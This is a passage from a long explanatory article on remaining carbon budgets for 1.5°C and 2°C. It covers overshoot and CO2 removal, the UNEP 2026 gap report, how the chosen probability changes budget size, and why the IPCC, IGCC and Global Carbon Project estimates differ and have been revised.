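The third experiment in *flat10MIP* is a more direct test of overshoot. After a century at 10 GtC a year, emissions fall steadily to zero over fifty years, bringing cumulative emissions to 1,250 GtC. Removals then grow to 10 GtC a year over the next fifty years and continue until the total is back to zero. The total passes 1,000 GtC on the way up in year 100 and on the way down in year 200. If temperature depended only on the total, it would be the same both times.

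Temperature at a given level of cumulative emissions is generally not the same on the way down as on the way up, and in most models the zero emissions commitment (ZEC) explains the difference. A model that keeps warming after emissions stop is hotter when removals bring cumulative emissions back down to 1,000 GtC than when emissions first reached that total, because delayed warming from earlier emissions counteracts the cooling from removals. Koven (2022) reports a similar result for simulations that run to 2300 with an overshoot and large removals. A positive ZEC therefore raises peak warming and slows the return to lower temperatures.

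Emulators may overestimate how much carbon removal lowers the temperature. Sanderson and colleagues found that two of the three they tested, including MAGICC, tended to cool more under removals than any of the complex models did. Researchers use emulators to judge whether a scenario brings the temperature back to 1.5°C, so some scenarios may include too little removal to achieve that.

Some consequences of an overshoot would remain even if the temperature fell back to the limit. Ice sheets that have lost mass and coral reefs that have died don't recover as quickly as the air cools. A budget expressed only in tonnes and peak temperature doesn't account for how long the world stays above the limit, which also affects the damage.

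### UNEP's 2026 report

On 21 October 2026, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published *The point of return*, its yearly report on the gap between countries' climate pledges and the cuts needed to meet the Paris limits. The report concludes that exceeding 1.5°C is "imminent and unavoidable", as quoted in Carbon Brief's news article *UNEP* (2026). UNEP means that warming averaged over several decades will pass the limit by more than 0.1°C.

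The lowest path still available has a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100, according to the executive summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's blog post *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026), from the European research partnership JPI Climate, puts the lowest peak at around 1.7°C at even odds. Rogelj (2026), who contributed to the UNEP report, notes that the lowest earlier pathways peaked at about 1.6°C. The gap between pledges and the 1.5°C pathway has therefore narrowed only because the pathway has worsened.

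Overshoot can be unavoidable even while 130 GtCO2 of the 1.5°C budget remains, because the budget doesn't account for how fast the world can stop emitting. It is calculated from the physics of the climate and assumptions about other pollutants. To stay within the budget, emissions falling in a straight line would have to reach zero by early 2032. UNEP's scenarios do account for the speed of change by limiting how quickly countries can build wind, solar, nuclear and CO2 storage, based on recent trends and planned projects. They also restrict the use of bioenergy to protect food supplies and wildlife.

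UNEP's figures fit the budget calculation well. On the lowest path, CO2 emissions reach net zero by about 2050. A straight line from 42 GtCO2 a year at the start of 2026 to zero at the start of 2050 adds up to:

½ × 42 × 24 ≈ 504 GtCO2

This is nearly equal to the 500 GtCO2 budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.7°C. It exceeds the 1.5°C budget by about 370 GtCO2, which is roughly how much the world would later have to remove. UNEP estimates 320 GtCO2 of removal over the century. The two figures needn't match exactly, because the amount also depends on how far methane and other pollutants fall.

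The path depends on immediate cuts as well as removals. Greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall to 18% below their 2025 level by 2030 and 45% below by 2035. If countries fully implemented their new pledges, emissions would fall 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035. Every five years of emissions at the current level adds around 200 GtCO2 and raises peak warming by about 0.1°C, which agrees with the 222 GtCO2 calculated above.

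### The dispute over relying on later removals

Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and colleagues argued in *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (2024) that governments shouldn't count on bringing the temperature back down as quickly as many scenarios suggest, because the climate may respond more strongly than expected and removals may not grow fast enough. They suggested that, as insurance, the world may need the capacity to remove several hundred GtCO2 more than central estimates imply. They concluded that only rapid near-term emissions cuts reliably reduce the risk.

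The budget equation shows why the insurance would have to be so large. The removal needed to return to 1.5°C is roughly what the world emits minus its 1.5°C budget. If it emits 500 GtCO2 from 2026, the amount depends on the TCRE:

| TCRE (°C per 1,000 GtCO2) | 1.5°C budget (GtCO2) | Removal needed (GtCO2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 370 | 130 |
| 0.45 | 130 | 370 |
| 0.63 | 30 | 470 |

The range comes only from the IPCC's *likely* values for the TCRE. A ZEC of +0.1°C would add 222 GtCO2 to the middle row. If countries had built just enough capacity for the central case, they would find out only after the peak that they needed much more.

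Defenders of planning for removals point out that fewer alternatives remain. UNEP published a separate report on overshoot in September 2026, and Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon* quotes its description of exceeding the limit and then coming back as "simply the best remaining option". If the world will pass 1.5°C anyway, refusing to plan for removals only makes it more likely that the temperature will stay high. In PBS's *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit, UN says*, UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, says that 1.5°C remains the goal but that the world must now approach it from above.

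The critics are concerned about what governments will do with that message. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) faults the September report for barely mentioning a phase-out of fossil fuels. A government that expects someone to remove its CO2 in 2070 has less reason to cut emissions in 2027, and the people who would have to pay for the removal can't object yet.

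Rogelj co-wrote both the 2024 paper and the September report, and both call for fast cuts now. The two sides differ mainly in emphasis, and the main question is whether governments will use removals in addition to those cuts or in place of them. The pledges so far are not encouraging on either count. Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *The CDR gap*, compared countries' plans for removals with scenarios that meet the Paris goal and found a shortfall of 0.3 GtCO2 a year in 2030, rising to 5.2 in 2050.

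That shortfall is a bigger problem than the asymmetry between emissions and removals. If removals were 10% less effective than the equation assumes, lowering the temperature by 0.1°C would take about 247 GtCO2 instead of 222. If countries delivered only half of the planned removals, the temperature would fall by only 0.05°C.

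## Choosing a probability of staying below the limit

Most of the budgets so far have been for an even chance of staying below a limit. Anyone who wants better odds has to accept a smaller budget. Forster and colleagues give these figures, in GtCO2 from the start of 2026:

| Chance of staying below the limit | 1.5°C | 1.7°C | 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 340 | 930 | 1,800 |
| 33% | 210 | 650 | 1,310 |
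| 50% | 130 | 500 | 1,050 |
| 67% | 80 | 390 | 860 |
| 83% | 30 | 300 | 690 |
| 90% | 10 | 250 | 600 |

Raising the chance of staying below the limit shrinks the budget by a larger share when the limit is lower. Going from a 50% to an 83% chance cuts the 2°C budget by a third and the 1.5°C budget by more than three quarters.

The 1.5°C column also shows how the chance of staying below 1.5°C falls as emissions continue. Climate Change Tracker projects that the 83% budget will run out during 2026. At 42 GtCO2 a year, the 67% budget lasts until late 2027, the 50% budget until early 2029 and the 33% budget until the end of 2030. Stopping global CO2 emissions on one of those dates would give roughly the matching chance of staying below the limit if the TCRE were the only uncertain quantity.

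### Where the percentages come from

The rows differ only in the value of the TCRE. For 1.5°C, the central calculation leaves 0.16°C of warming for CO2 and then subtracts 220 GtCO2 for recent emissions and feedbacks. Putting the two ends of the IPCC's *likely* range for the TCRE into it gives:

0.16 ÷ 0.27 × 1,000 − 220 ≈ 373 GtCO2

0.16 ÷ 0.63 × 1,000 − 220 ≈ 34 GtCO2

These are close to the published budgets for 17% and 83%. The first is a little too high, partly because the ends of the TCRE range correspond more exactly to 16% and 84%. A small change in TCRE affects the budget more at the low end of the range, where raising it from 0.27 to 0.28°C reduces the budget by 21 GtCO2.

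The other rows come from the same bell curve, centred at 0.45°C with a standard deviation of 0.18°C. The curve gives a 67% chance that the TCRE is below 0.53°C, and using 0.53°C in the calculation gives a 67% budget of about 82 GtCO2. That budget keeps warming below 1.5°C as long as the TCRE is no higher than 0.53°C. The 90% budget uses a TCRE of 0.68°C.

Earth has, to a good approximation, a single TCRE, and the percentages describe how sure scientists are about its value. They don't mean that warming would stay below the limit in 67 out of 100 similar worlds. If researchers measured the TCRE exactly, every row would give the same budget.

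The calculation divides by the TCRE, so a symmetrical bell curve produces lopsided budgets. For 1.5°C, lowering the probability of staying below the limit from 50% to 17% adds 210 GtCO2 to the budget, while raising it from 50% to 83% removes only 100 GtCO2.

Assuming a bell curve for the TCRE allows a chance of just under 1% that it is negative, which would mean that CO2 cools the planet. Lamboll and colleagues tried a lognormal curve, which excludes negative values and has a longer upper tail. This raised the budget for a 50% chance by 22 GtCO2 for 1.5°C and 105 GtCO2 for 2°C, but changed the budgets for a 90% chance by no more than 10 GtCO2.

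### Adding the other uncertainties

Forster and colleagues' percentages account only for uncertainty in the TCRE. An 83% budget gives an 83% chance of staying below the limit only if past warming, non-CO2 warming, the feedbacks and the zero emissions commitment (ZEC) all match their central estimates.

Uncertainty in the ZEC affects the budget most when the chosen chance of staying below the limit is high. Lamboll and colleagues normally give the ZEC a standard deviation of 0.19°C. When they raised this to 0.3°C, the 1.5°C budget fell by 1 GtCO2 for a 50% chance, 93 GtCO2 for a 66% chance and 319 GtCO2 for a 90% chance. The 50% budget barely changed because the wider spread made both higher and lower warming than expected more likely. Budgets for higher chances shrank because they have to allow for more of the high-warming outcomes.

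Lamboll and colleagues combine the uncertainties in the TCRE, the ZEC, the feedbacks and the climate's response to non-CO2 pollutants. Their budgets for an 83% chance of staying below the limit are −200 GtCO2 for 1.5°C and 600 GtCO2 for 2°C, counted from the start of 2023. The world has emitted about 125 GtCO2 since then, so the remaining budgets are now −325 and 475 GtCO2, compared with 30 and 690 in the table.

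The supplement to Forster and colleagues' paper arrives at negative budgets for low limits and high odds in the same way. At 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2, a standard deviation of 0.19°C in the ZEC is equivalent to about 420 GtCO2. The even-chance budget of 130 GtCO2 is less than a third of that, so a rough estimate gives only about a 62% chance that any budget for 1.5°C remained at the start of 2026. The table implies a chance of more than 90%. If the ZEC is only half as large, as the newer experiments with steady emissions suggest for today's total, the rough estimate rises to about 70%.

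The 2°C percentages are also too optimistic, though by less. Interpolating between Lamboll and colleagues' results gives a world that kept to the 600 GtCO2 budget somewhat less than an 80% chance of staying below 2°C, rather than 90%.

In their 2021 paper, Matthews and colleagues combined the uncertainties in a different way. They wrote the budget in terms of quantities that observations can constrain:

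Budget = E × [(T_lim − T_ZEC) ÷ T_now × (1 − f_future) ÷ (1 − f_now) − 1]

E is all the CO2 emitted so far and T_now is human-induced warming to date. The two f terms are the non-CO2 share of total human forcing, now and when CO2 emissions reach net zero. With their central values for the end of 2019, the calculation for 1.5°C is:

2,350 × [1.5 ÷ 1.18 × 0.817 ÷ 0.86 − 1] ≈ 490 GtCO2

They then repeated the calculation many times, each time drawing a random value for each quantity from its range. The median budget was 440 GtCO2, so including the uncertainties lowered even the central estimate. The budget was 230 GtCO2 for a 67% chance and 670 GtCO2 for a 33% chance. In 17% of cases, the budget was already below zero.

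Removing the uncertainty in the ZEC alone raised the 67% budget from 230 to 300 GtCO2. Doing the same for past warming raised it to 290, and for present non-CO2 forcing to 260. Uncertainty in past emissions had almost no effect, because higher past emissions imply a lower TCRE, and so a larger total budget, but also mean that the world has used more of it.

Once the 250 GtCO2 emitted from 2020 to 2025 is subtracted, Matthews and colleagues' method leaves 190 GtCO2 for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C and about −20 GtCO2 for a 67% chance. Forster and colleagues give 130 GtCO2 for an even chance and 80 GtCO2 for a 67% chance.

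Matthews and colleagues left uncertainty about future methane and aerosol emissions out of their probabilities because these emissions depend on human decisions, which they think a probability distribution doesn't represent well. They report the effect separately, as a shift in the budget of up to 170 GtCO2 in either direction. This approach is more useful for governments, because a "67% chance" that included a guess about methane policy would partly be a prediction of their own decisions.

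### Readings of "well below 2°C"

A limit and a probability need to be stated together because the same budget fits many pairs of them. In Forster and colleagues' full results, 130 GtCO2 gives a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C and a 90% chance of staying below 1.6°C. A budget of 480 GtCO2 gives a 10% chance for 1.5°C and a 90% chance for 1.9°C. In *Emissions Pathways*, Climate Action Tracker, a project that assesses governments' climate policies, describes a scenario in which countries meet their net zero targets both as a median of 1.9°C and as "likely below 2.1°C", which sounds safer although the emissions are the same.

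Choosing a temperature limit and the probability of staying below it is a value judgement. The Paris Agreement does not specify a probability for its upper limit of "well below 2°C", which researchers have read as anything from a 66% to a 90% chance of staying below 2°C.

Peters (2017), in *What does «well below 2°C» mean?*, argued for the looser reading. He calculated that a 66% chance of staying below 2°C implied median warming of about 1.6°C, so a world that achieved those odds would come close to limiting warming to 1.5°C. The implied median is now about 1.9°C, because the 860 GtCO2 budget that gives a 67% chance of staying below 2°C also gives an even chance of staying below 1.9°C. Peters used an older and wider range for the TCRE, and his result is consistent with applying that range to all warming since pre-industrial times. The present method starts from measured warming and treats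 only future CO2 warming as uncertain, so median warming can be much closer to 2°C for the same odds.

Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues (2022), in *An emission pathway classification reflecting the Paris Agreement climate objectives*, argue for at least a 90% chance of keeping warming below 2°C. In 2010, governments had agreed to keep warming "below 2°C", which people commonly took to mean a *likely* outcome, with a chance of more than 66%. The Paris Agreement's wording is stronger, and the next step up on the IPCC's scale is *very likely*, which means at least 90%. *Research update*, from the European climate research project CONSTRAIN, makes the same argument and applies the 90% to never exceeding 2°C.

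They are right that the wording became stricter, and a reading that leaves the odds at 66% gives the word "well" no effect. But the argument for 90% in particular is weaker. The IPCC designed its scale to describe scientists' confidence, and nothing in the agreement refers to it. "Well below" could just as easily mean a lower temperature, such as 1.7°C, with the odds left open. In practice the two approaches lead to similar budgets:

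| Reading of "well below 2°C" | Budget from 2026 (GtCO2) | Net zero CO2 on a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 67% chance of 2°C | 860 | 2066 |
| 83% chance of 2°C | 690 | 2058 |
| 90% chance of 2°C | 600 | 2054 |
| 50% chance of 1.7°C | 500 | 2049 |

Requiring a 90% chance of staying below the limit instead of 67% reduces the remaining budget by 260 GtCO2, or about six years of present emissions. The choice also determines which scenarios count as meeting the Paris Agreement. The IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions has a category of 343 scenarios that "limit warming to 2°C (>67%)", but Schleussner and colleagues found that none of them has a 90% chance of staying below 2°C. Of the 114 scenarios in the IPCC's strictest category, 58 have that chance.

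A probability of staying below the limit also needs a date, as that strictest category shows. It is called "limit warming to 1.5°C (>50%) with no or limited overshoot", but the ">50%" refers to 2100. The typical scenario in the category has a 60% chance of being above 1.5°C at peak warming, and this chance drops to 30% by 2100. A carbon budget is stricter in this respect because it applies to peak warming.

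### Two ways to understand an even chance

Rogelj offers two interpretations of a 50% budget. In the first, the world keeps to the budget and has an even chance of staying below the limit. In the second, governments start with the budget and revise it as they learn more, with an even chance that they will have to tighten their policies later to stay below the limit.

The second interpretation is more appealing, but it works only if governments learn the true budget in time. Suppose the world aims for the 500 GtCO2 budget for 1.7°C, with emissions falling in a straight line from 42 GtCO2 a year to zero at the end of 2049. If the TCRE is really 0.63°C, the budget is only about 300 GtCO2. Governments that found this out at the start of 2031 would have emitted 188 GtCO2 and have 112 left. They would need to reach net zero in 2037, twelve years earlier than planned. If they found out at the start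 of 2036, they would have emitted about 333 GtCO2, and only removals could bring warming back to 1.7°C.

The IPCC's range for the TCRE narrowed by only about a quarter in eight years, from 0.8–2.5°C per 1,000 GtC in 2013 to 1.0–2.3°C in 2021. At that pace, governments in 2036 will still not know whether the TCRE is high. If they adopt an even-chance budget for 1.7°C, they are therefore unlikely to learn in time that it needs correcting. They have more time for 2°C but almost none for 1.5°C, since the 1.5°C budget for a high TCRE has run out as of 2026.

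### How strict the odds should be

Climate damage probably rises faster than temperature, which is an argument for choosing better odds. Emitting 600 GtCO2 instead of 860 avoids 0.07°C of warming if the TCRE is at the low end of its range, 0.12°C at the centre and 0.16°C at the high end. The smaller budget therefore prevents the most warming when the planet is hottest.

The importance of uncertainty in the TCRE depends on how steeply damage rises with warming. If each tenth of a degree did the same harm, the average benefit of the smaller budget would equal its benefit in the central case, and the uncertainty would be no reason for extra caution. But suppose the harm from each tenth of a degree doubles for every 0.2°C of warming. With 860 GtCO2, peak warming would be about 1.7, 1.9 or 2.1°C, depending on the TCRE. If all three were equally likely, the average benefit would be about 30% larger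 than in the central case. Steeply rising damage therefore justifies a stricter budget than the central estimate alone would, but the cost of meeting that budget still matters even when damage rises this steeply.

The cost argument against caution is that it usually proves unnecessary. The 90% budget for 2°C would be smaller than necessary in nine cases out of ten, and in the central case the world could have emitted 450 GtCO2 more. Money spent on replacing power stations and factories early can't be spent on hospitals, or on sea walls that would help whatever the TCRE is.

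A break-even calculation with invented figures puts the two arguments together. If the extra cuts cost an average of $200 a tonne, avoiding 260 GtCO2 costs $52 trillion. It raises the chance of staying below 2°C from 67% to 90%, or by 23 percentage points. If the only harm came from crossing 2°C, the cuts would be worthwhile when that harm exceeded:

$52 trillion ÷ 0.23 ≈ $226 trillion

The true threshold would be lower, because less warming also reduces damage below 2°C and limits how far the world goes past 2°C if it crosses that level. But the answer depends on what a life or a submerged coastline is worth and how much weight to give people who aren't born yet, which climate science can't determine.

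Cost is a better argument against aiming for near-certainty than against aiming for a 90% chance of staying below the limit. Between 50% and 90%, each additional percentage point reduces the 2°C budget by about 11 GtCO2. Between 90% and 99%, each point would reduce it by nearly twice as much, and those tonnes would be the most expensive to avoid because emissions would already be falling fast. Even a 90% budget leaves a one-in-ten chance of exceeding the limit, which is far higher than the one-in-a-million yearly chance used earlier to illustrate a ceiling on AI risk.

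The two possible mistakes also differ in how easily people can correct them. If the TCRE turns out to be low, governments can slow their cuts, although they can't recover what they have already spent. If it turns out to be high, the CO2 is already in the air, and Schleussner and colleagues warn that scenarios relying on very large amounts of CO2 removal exceed what researchers consider sustainable. For 2°C, this difference favours starting with a budget nearer the 90% end. It no longer helps for 1.5°C, because the 90% budget at the start of 2026 was less than three months of emissions.

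## Why published budgets differ and keep changing

Published carbon budgets differ even when the temperature limit and the probability are the same. The table lists the main estimates, in GtCO2, for a 50% chance of staying below each limit. The last two columns show what remains of each budget from the start of 2026, after subtracting the CO2 emitted since its original starting date.

| Estimate | Counted from | 1.5°C | 2°C | 1.5°C, from 2026 | 2°C, from 2026 |
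|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR5 (2014) | 2011 | 550 | 1,300 | about −70 | about 680 |
| SR1.5 (2018) | 2018 | 580 | 1,500 | about 250 | about 1,170 |
| AR6 (2021) | 2020 | 500 | 1,350 | 250 | 1,100 |
| Lamboll and colleagues (2023) | 2023 | 250 | 1,200 | about 125 | about 1,075 |
| IGCC, 2025 edition | 2025 | 130 | 1,050 | 90 | 1,010 |
| Global Carbon Project, 2025 edition | 2026 | 170 | 1,055 | 170 | 1,055 |
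| IGCC, 2026 edition | 2026 | 130 | 1,050 | 130 | 1,050 |
| Global Carbon Project, 2026 edition | 2027 | 150 | – | about 190 | – |

The AR5 figures come from the IPCC's 2014 synthesis report. SR1.5 gives budgets of 580 and 1,500 GtCO2. Rogelj and colleagues calculate 480 and 1,400 GtCO2 because they subtract 100 GtCO2 for permafrost and other feedbacks, which the IPCC reported separately.

Some differences disappear once the budgets are counted from the same date. SR1.5 and AR6, for example, then give nearly the same budget for 1.5°C. But the 1.5°C budget grew by about 320 GtCO2 between AR5 and SR1.5, and it has shrunk by roughly half since AR6. The 2°C budget also grew after AR5, but every estimate since 2018 falls between 1,010 and 1,170 GtCO2.

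### Why the budget grew after AR5

For AR5, the IPCC took its main budgets directly from Earth system models, which simulate the carbon cycle along with the atmosphere and ocean. In outline, researchers ran each model from the 19th century onwards, noted its total CO2 emissions when warming reached 1.5°C, and compared that total with emissions to date. Any error in a model's simulation of the past therefore carried over into the remaining budget.

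An example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose the real world has warmed by 1.0°C after emitting 1,900 GtCO2, while a model has warmed by 1.1°C after only 1,800. From then on, both warm by 0.5°C per 1,000 GtCO2, counting the effect of other gases. The model reaches 1.5°C after another 800 GtCO2, at a total of 2,600. Subtracting the 1,900 GtCO2 of real emissions from that total leaves a budget of 700. But the real world can warm by another 0.5°C before it reaches 1.5°C, which allows 1,000 GtCO2. The calculated budget is therefore 300 GtCO2 too low, 200 because of the model's extra 0.1°C of warming and 100 because of its lower past emissions.

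Rogelj reports that the budget for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C was about 300 GtCO2 larger in AR6 than in AR5, after adjusting for emissions between the two reports. He attributes the increase to methods that start from the warming observed so far and so don't carry historical modelling errors into the future.

The correction came from a change in the starting point, not from a finding that scientists had overestimated how strongly the climate responds to CO2. The midpoint of the IPCC's range for the TCRE was the same in AR5 and AR6.

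### The dispute over Millar and colleagues

The larger budget attracted wide attention in September 2017, when Richard Millar and colleagues published *Emission budgets and pathways consistent with limiting warming to 1.5 °C*. They estimated that human-induced warming had reached about 0.9°C in 2015, then used climate models to estimate how much CO2 the world could emit during the next 0.6°C of warming. In two thirds of the models, the amount was at least 750 GtCO2 from 2015, about 18 years of emissions at the time. The corresponding AR5 budget would have been about 240 GtCO2.

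Some newspapers presented the paper as an admission that climate models had exaggerated global warming. Millar's team rejected that interpretation. They had found that staying below 1.5°C was still physically possible, but it would require emissions cuts far faster than any the world had achieved.

Other climate scientists questioned the estimate of 0.9°C for warming to date. It relied on a temperature record that had few measurements from the fast-warming Arctic and used sea-surface temperatures where the models used air temperatures. If warming to date was 1.0°C, the budget would be about 220 GtCO2 smaller.

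This criticism largely prevailed in SR1.5. The IPCC adopted the idea of starting from observed warming, but it used 0.97°C for 2006–2015, which was already more than Millar's team had estimated for 2015 alone. For a 66% chance of staying below 1.5°C, counted from 2018, the three budgets were:

| Estimate | Budget (GtCO2) |
|---|---|
| AR5, less emissions since 2011 | about 110 |
| Millar and colleagues, less emissions since 2015 | about 625 |
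| SR1.5 | 420 |

Millar's team was therefore right that the AR5 budget was too small, but probably overcorrected. Rogelj and Forster, who had both worked on the 2017 paper, later helped develop the equation that separates warming to date from the other terms.

AR6 changed the starting point again, lowering the estimate of warming for 2006–2015 from 0.97 to 0.94°C. This alone added about 65 GtCO2 to the even-chance budget, but the final figure barely changed, partly because the IPCC now subtracted the feedbacks in its main results. A narrower range for the TCRE had a larger effect on budgets with a higher chance of staying within the limit. For a 67% chance, it added about 50 GtCO2 to the 1.5°C budget and 100 GtCO2 to the 2°C budget.

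### Crossing a limit and avoiding it

Budgets also differ because researchers stop counting emissions at different points. Rogelj and colleagues describe four kinds of budget:

| Kind of budget | What researchers count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold exceedance | Emissions until warming crosses the limit | The scenario goes on to break the limit |
| Threshold avoidance | Emissions in scenarios that never cross the limit | There is no obvious date to stop counting, and scenarios that stay far below the limit also qualify |
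| Peak temperature | Emissions that keep peak warming to the limit, usually up to about net zero CO2 | It depends on how much non-CO2 pollution remains at that point |
| Threshold return | Emissions minus removals until warming has risen above the limit and come back to it | It depends on how the climate responds to removals |

The main AR5 budgets and those of Millar and colleagues are exceedance budgets. They are easy to calculate from a few runs of a complex model, because almost any scenario with high emissions eventually crosses 1.5°C. But they don't directly show how much CO2 the world can emit without crossing the limit, which is what governments ask.

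Two opposite errors can arise. If emissions are still high when the temperature crosses the limit, the latest CO2 has not yet had its full effect, so the budget looks too large. A scenario with high emissions may also include much more methane than one that reaches net zero CO2, and the extra methane uses up more of the permitted warming, so the budget looks too small. The AR5 exceedance budgets used non-CO2 pollution from a scenario with very high emissions, which may be one reason the 2°C budget also grew afterwards.

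The 2014 synthesis report also included budgets from scenarios that stay below the limit. For a 66% chance of staying below 2°C, the exceedance method gave a budget of 1,000 GtCO2 from 2011, and the scenarios that stayed below 2°C gave 750–1,400 GtCO2 from 2011 to peak warming. This range partly reflects how far below the limit the scenarios stay, so it is a poor measure of scientific uncertainty.

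The IPCC and the IGCC group now calculate peak temperature budgets, which apply to a limit that warming is never supposed to exceed. Return budgets, which apply when warming exceeds a limit and later falls back to it, are becoming more relevant as the world approaches 1.5°C. On the lowest path in UNEP's 2026 report, the world emits about 504 GtCO2 and later removes 320, for a net total of 184 GtCO2. That path therefore has a peak budget of about 500 GtCO2 for 1.7°C and a return budget of about 180 GtCO2 for 1.5°C. Quoting the 180 GtCO2 figure without explanation would make the path look much stricter than it is.

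### From 500 to 130 GtCO2

In AR6, the even-chance budget for 1.5°C was 500 GtCO2 from the start of 2020. The 2026 IGCC estimate is 130 GtCO2 from the start of 2026, a fall of 370. Forster and colleagues attribute it to four causes:

| Cause | Reduction (GtCO2) |
|---|---|
| CO2 emitted from 2020 to 2025 | about 250 |
| Revised estimates of aerosols, which imply more warming as the air gets cleaner | about 100 |
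| Newer emissions scenarios | about 10 |
| Higher estimates of past warming | a few tens |

Emissions account for about two thirds of the fall, and the aerosol revision explains most of the rest. Lamboll and colleagues had already included that revision in 2023, which is the main reason their budget, converted to 2026, is half as large as the one in AR6.

The four items add up to slightly more than 370 GtCO2. If the first three are right, higher past warming accounts for only about 10 GtCO2, rather than a few tens. "A few tens" fits the 2025 edition better. That edition also put the budget at 130 GtCO2, but the world had emitted only about 210 GtCO2 since 2020, so the warming revision accounted for about 50 GtCO2. The 2026 edition's lower-than-expected estimate of warming has probably reversed most of that revision.

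The same fall in the budget can also be broken down by the terms of the budget equation. Between AR6 and the 2026 update, the reference decade moved from 2010–2019 to 2016–2025, and human-induced warming rose from 1.07 to 1.24°C. At 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2, that 0.17°C corresponds to 378 GtCO2, which is slightly more than the whole reduction, so the other terms together hardly changed.

The aerosol revision raised the non-CO2 term, while moving the reference decade forward should lower it, because some non-CO2 warming that used to lie in the future becomes part of warming to date. Since these changes act in opposite directions, a reader who compared only the terms of the equation could miss both.

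### Why the Global Carbon Project's figure is higher

For the same starting date, January 2026, the Global Carbon Project put the 1.5°C budget at 170 GtCO2 and the IGCC group put it at 130. The difference comes mainly from how the Global Carbon Project combines existing estimates. Friedlingstein (2026), in *Global Carbon Budget 2025*, takes the AR6 budget and the one from the IGCC group's 2025 edition, subtracts the emissions since each starting date, and averages the results:

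| Limit | AR6, from 2026 | IGCC 2025, from 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 250 | 90 | 170 |
| 1.7°C | 600 | 450 | 525 |
| 2°C | 1,100 | 1,010 | 1,055 |

In November 2025, the Global Carbon Project published a remaining carbon budget 80 GtCO2 larger than the latest IGCC estimate for the same date. The gap narrowed to 40 GtCO2 in June 2026, when the IGCC group raised its estimate for January 2026 from 90 to 130 GtCO2.

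In November 2026, the Global Carbon Project put the remaining budget at 150 GtCO2. This figure appears to count from January 2027. しんぶん赤旗's *「１．５度目標」守るには* (2026), an article in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, describes it as the amount the world can emit from next year. The Global Carbon Project's previous edition also counted from the January after publication.

The arithmetic also supports this date. The world is on course to emit 43.3 GtCO2 in 2026. Subtracting that from 250 and from the new IGCC figure of 130 leaves about 207 and 87 GtCO2, which average 147, or 150 after rounding. If the budget counted from January 2026, the average would be 190. The Global Carbon Project therefore seems to have kept its method and replaced the old IGCC estimate with the new one.

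The new figure is only 20 GtCO2 below the previous one, although the world will have emitted more than twice that amount during 2026. The IGCC estimate didn't fall between its last two editions, and it has half the weight in the average.

The different starting dates also make the two groups' budgets seem closer than they are. The published figures, 130 and 150 GtCO2, differ by 20 GtCO2, but the IGCC budget is about 87 GtCO2 when counted from January 2027, which makes the gap about 60 GtCO2.

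Revisions to emissions data matter much less. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the latest edition raised estimates of past fossil emissions by around 0.3 GtCO2 a year, largely because cement reabsorbs less CO2 than researchers had thought. That adds up to less than 2 GtCO2 from 2020 to 2025.

Averaging the two estimates keeps the published figure steadier and gives weight to the one that went through the IPCC's full review. But the estimates are not independent, because the IGCC group uses the AR6 method with newer data. Averaging its result with the original therefore brings back half of what the update was meant to correct, including the older aerosol estimates. The IGCC figure reflects current evidence better, although the uncertainty is much larger than the difference between the two estimates. Friedlingstein notes that the two sets of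 estimates overlap once all the uncertainties are included. For 2°C the choice hardly matters, because the two estimates differ by less than a tenth.

### Budgets as a guide to policy

Some researchers doubt that governments should rely on a number that changes so often. Oliver Geden, a German political scientist, argued in *Climate advisers must maintain integrity* (2015) that advisers kept finding ways to present climate targets as achievable even though emissions were still rising. One way was to let scenarios exceed the carbon budget and remove the extra CO2 later. Politicians could then keep the target without making the cuts it had originally required.

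Revisions to the budget could similarly lead a government that had done little since 2014 to conclude that waiting had done no harm. By the AR5 estimate, the world used up its budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C in 2024. By the SR1.5 and AR6 estimates, it would do so at the end of 2031 at current emissions.

But the revisions have gone in both directions. The date when the budget runs out moved earlier, to early 2028, in the 2025 IGCC edition, then later, to early 2029, in the 2026 edition. A government that delayed cuts in 2018 because the budget had grown would have lost about half the extra time by 2025.

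When AR6 came out, a critic on Twitter told Rogelj that publishing the 500 GtCO2 figure legitimised emitting that much more. He replied that the IPCC's task is to assess the evidence, and that he hoped the urgency would affect how people used its reports. That division of labour is reasonable. If scientists chose a smaller number because they expected governments to misuse the larger one, readers could not tell whether the number reflected the evidence or a political tactic.

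In *Beyond carbon budgets* (2018), Glen Peters argued that researchers should explain the choices behind their different results instead of looking for a single correct budget. One study at the time estimated that about 20 years of current emissions remained for 1.5°C, while another found that the budget was already used up, and he considered both defensible. Bård Lahn's *A history of the global carbon budget* (2020) traces how the idea developed between science and policy, which helps explain why some of those choices are political as well as technical.

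News coverage can make carbon budgets seem more precise than they are. *Global carbon emissions on track to exhaust 1.5°C budget in three years* reports the 2025 IGCC estimate, which left a little more than three years from the start of 2025. A year later, the new estimate again left a little more than three years. Readers who took the first figure as a countdown could reasonably have expected the second to be about a year shorter.

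Rogelj and colleagues accept that the wide range of estimates had reduced enthusiasm for using budgets to set policy. They respond with the budget equation, which lets readers trace each revision as long as researchers report the value of every term.

The method has worked well for explaining changes. It shows that most of the fall since AR6 came from emissions and most of the rest from aerosols, so readers can tell whether the science or the world has changed. But it can't keep the budget stable, and a single term can hide several changes. Between SR1.5 and AR6, the IPCC updated its estimates of climate sensitivity, the carbon cycle and the effects of tens of gases, yet its estimate of non-CO2 warming stayed the same, which Rogelj calls pure luck.

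The revisions also matter more to plans for 1.5°C than to plans for 2°C. If CO2 emissions fell in a straight line, the estimates since 2018 would require them to reach net zero between 2030 and 2037 for 1.5°C, and between 2074 and 2081 for 2°C. Both ranges span seven years, which makes a large difference to a plan that has to finish within twelve years but much less to one that lasts half a century.

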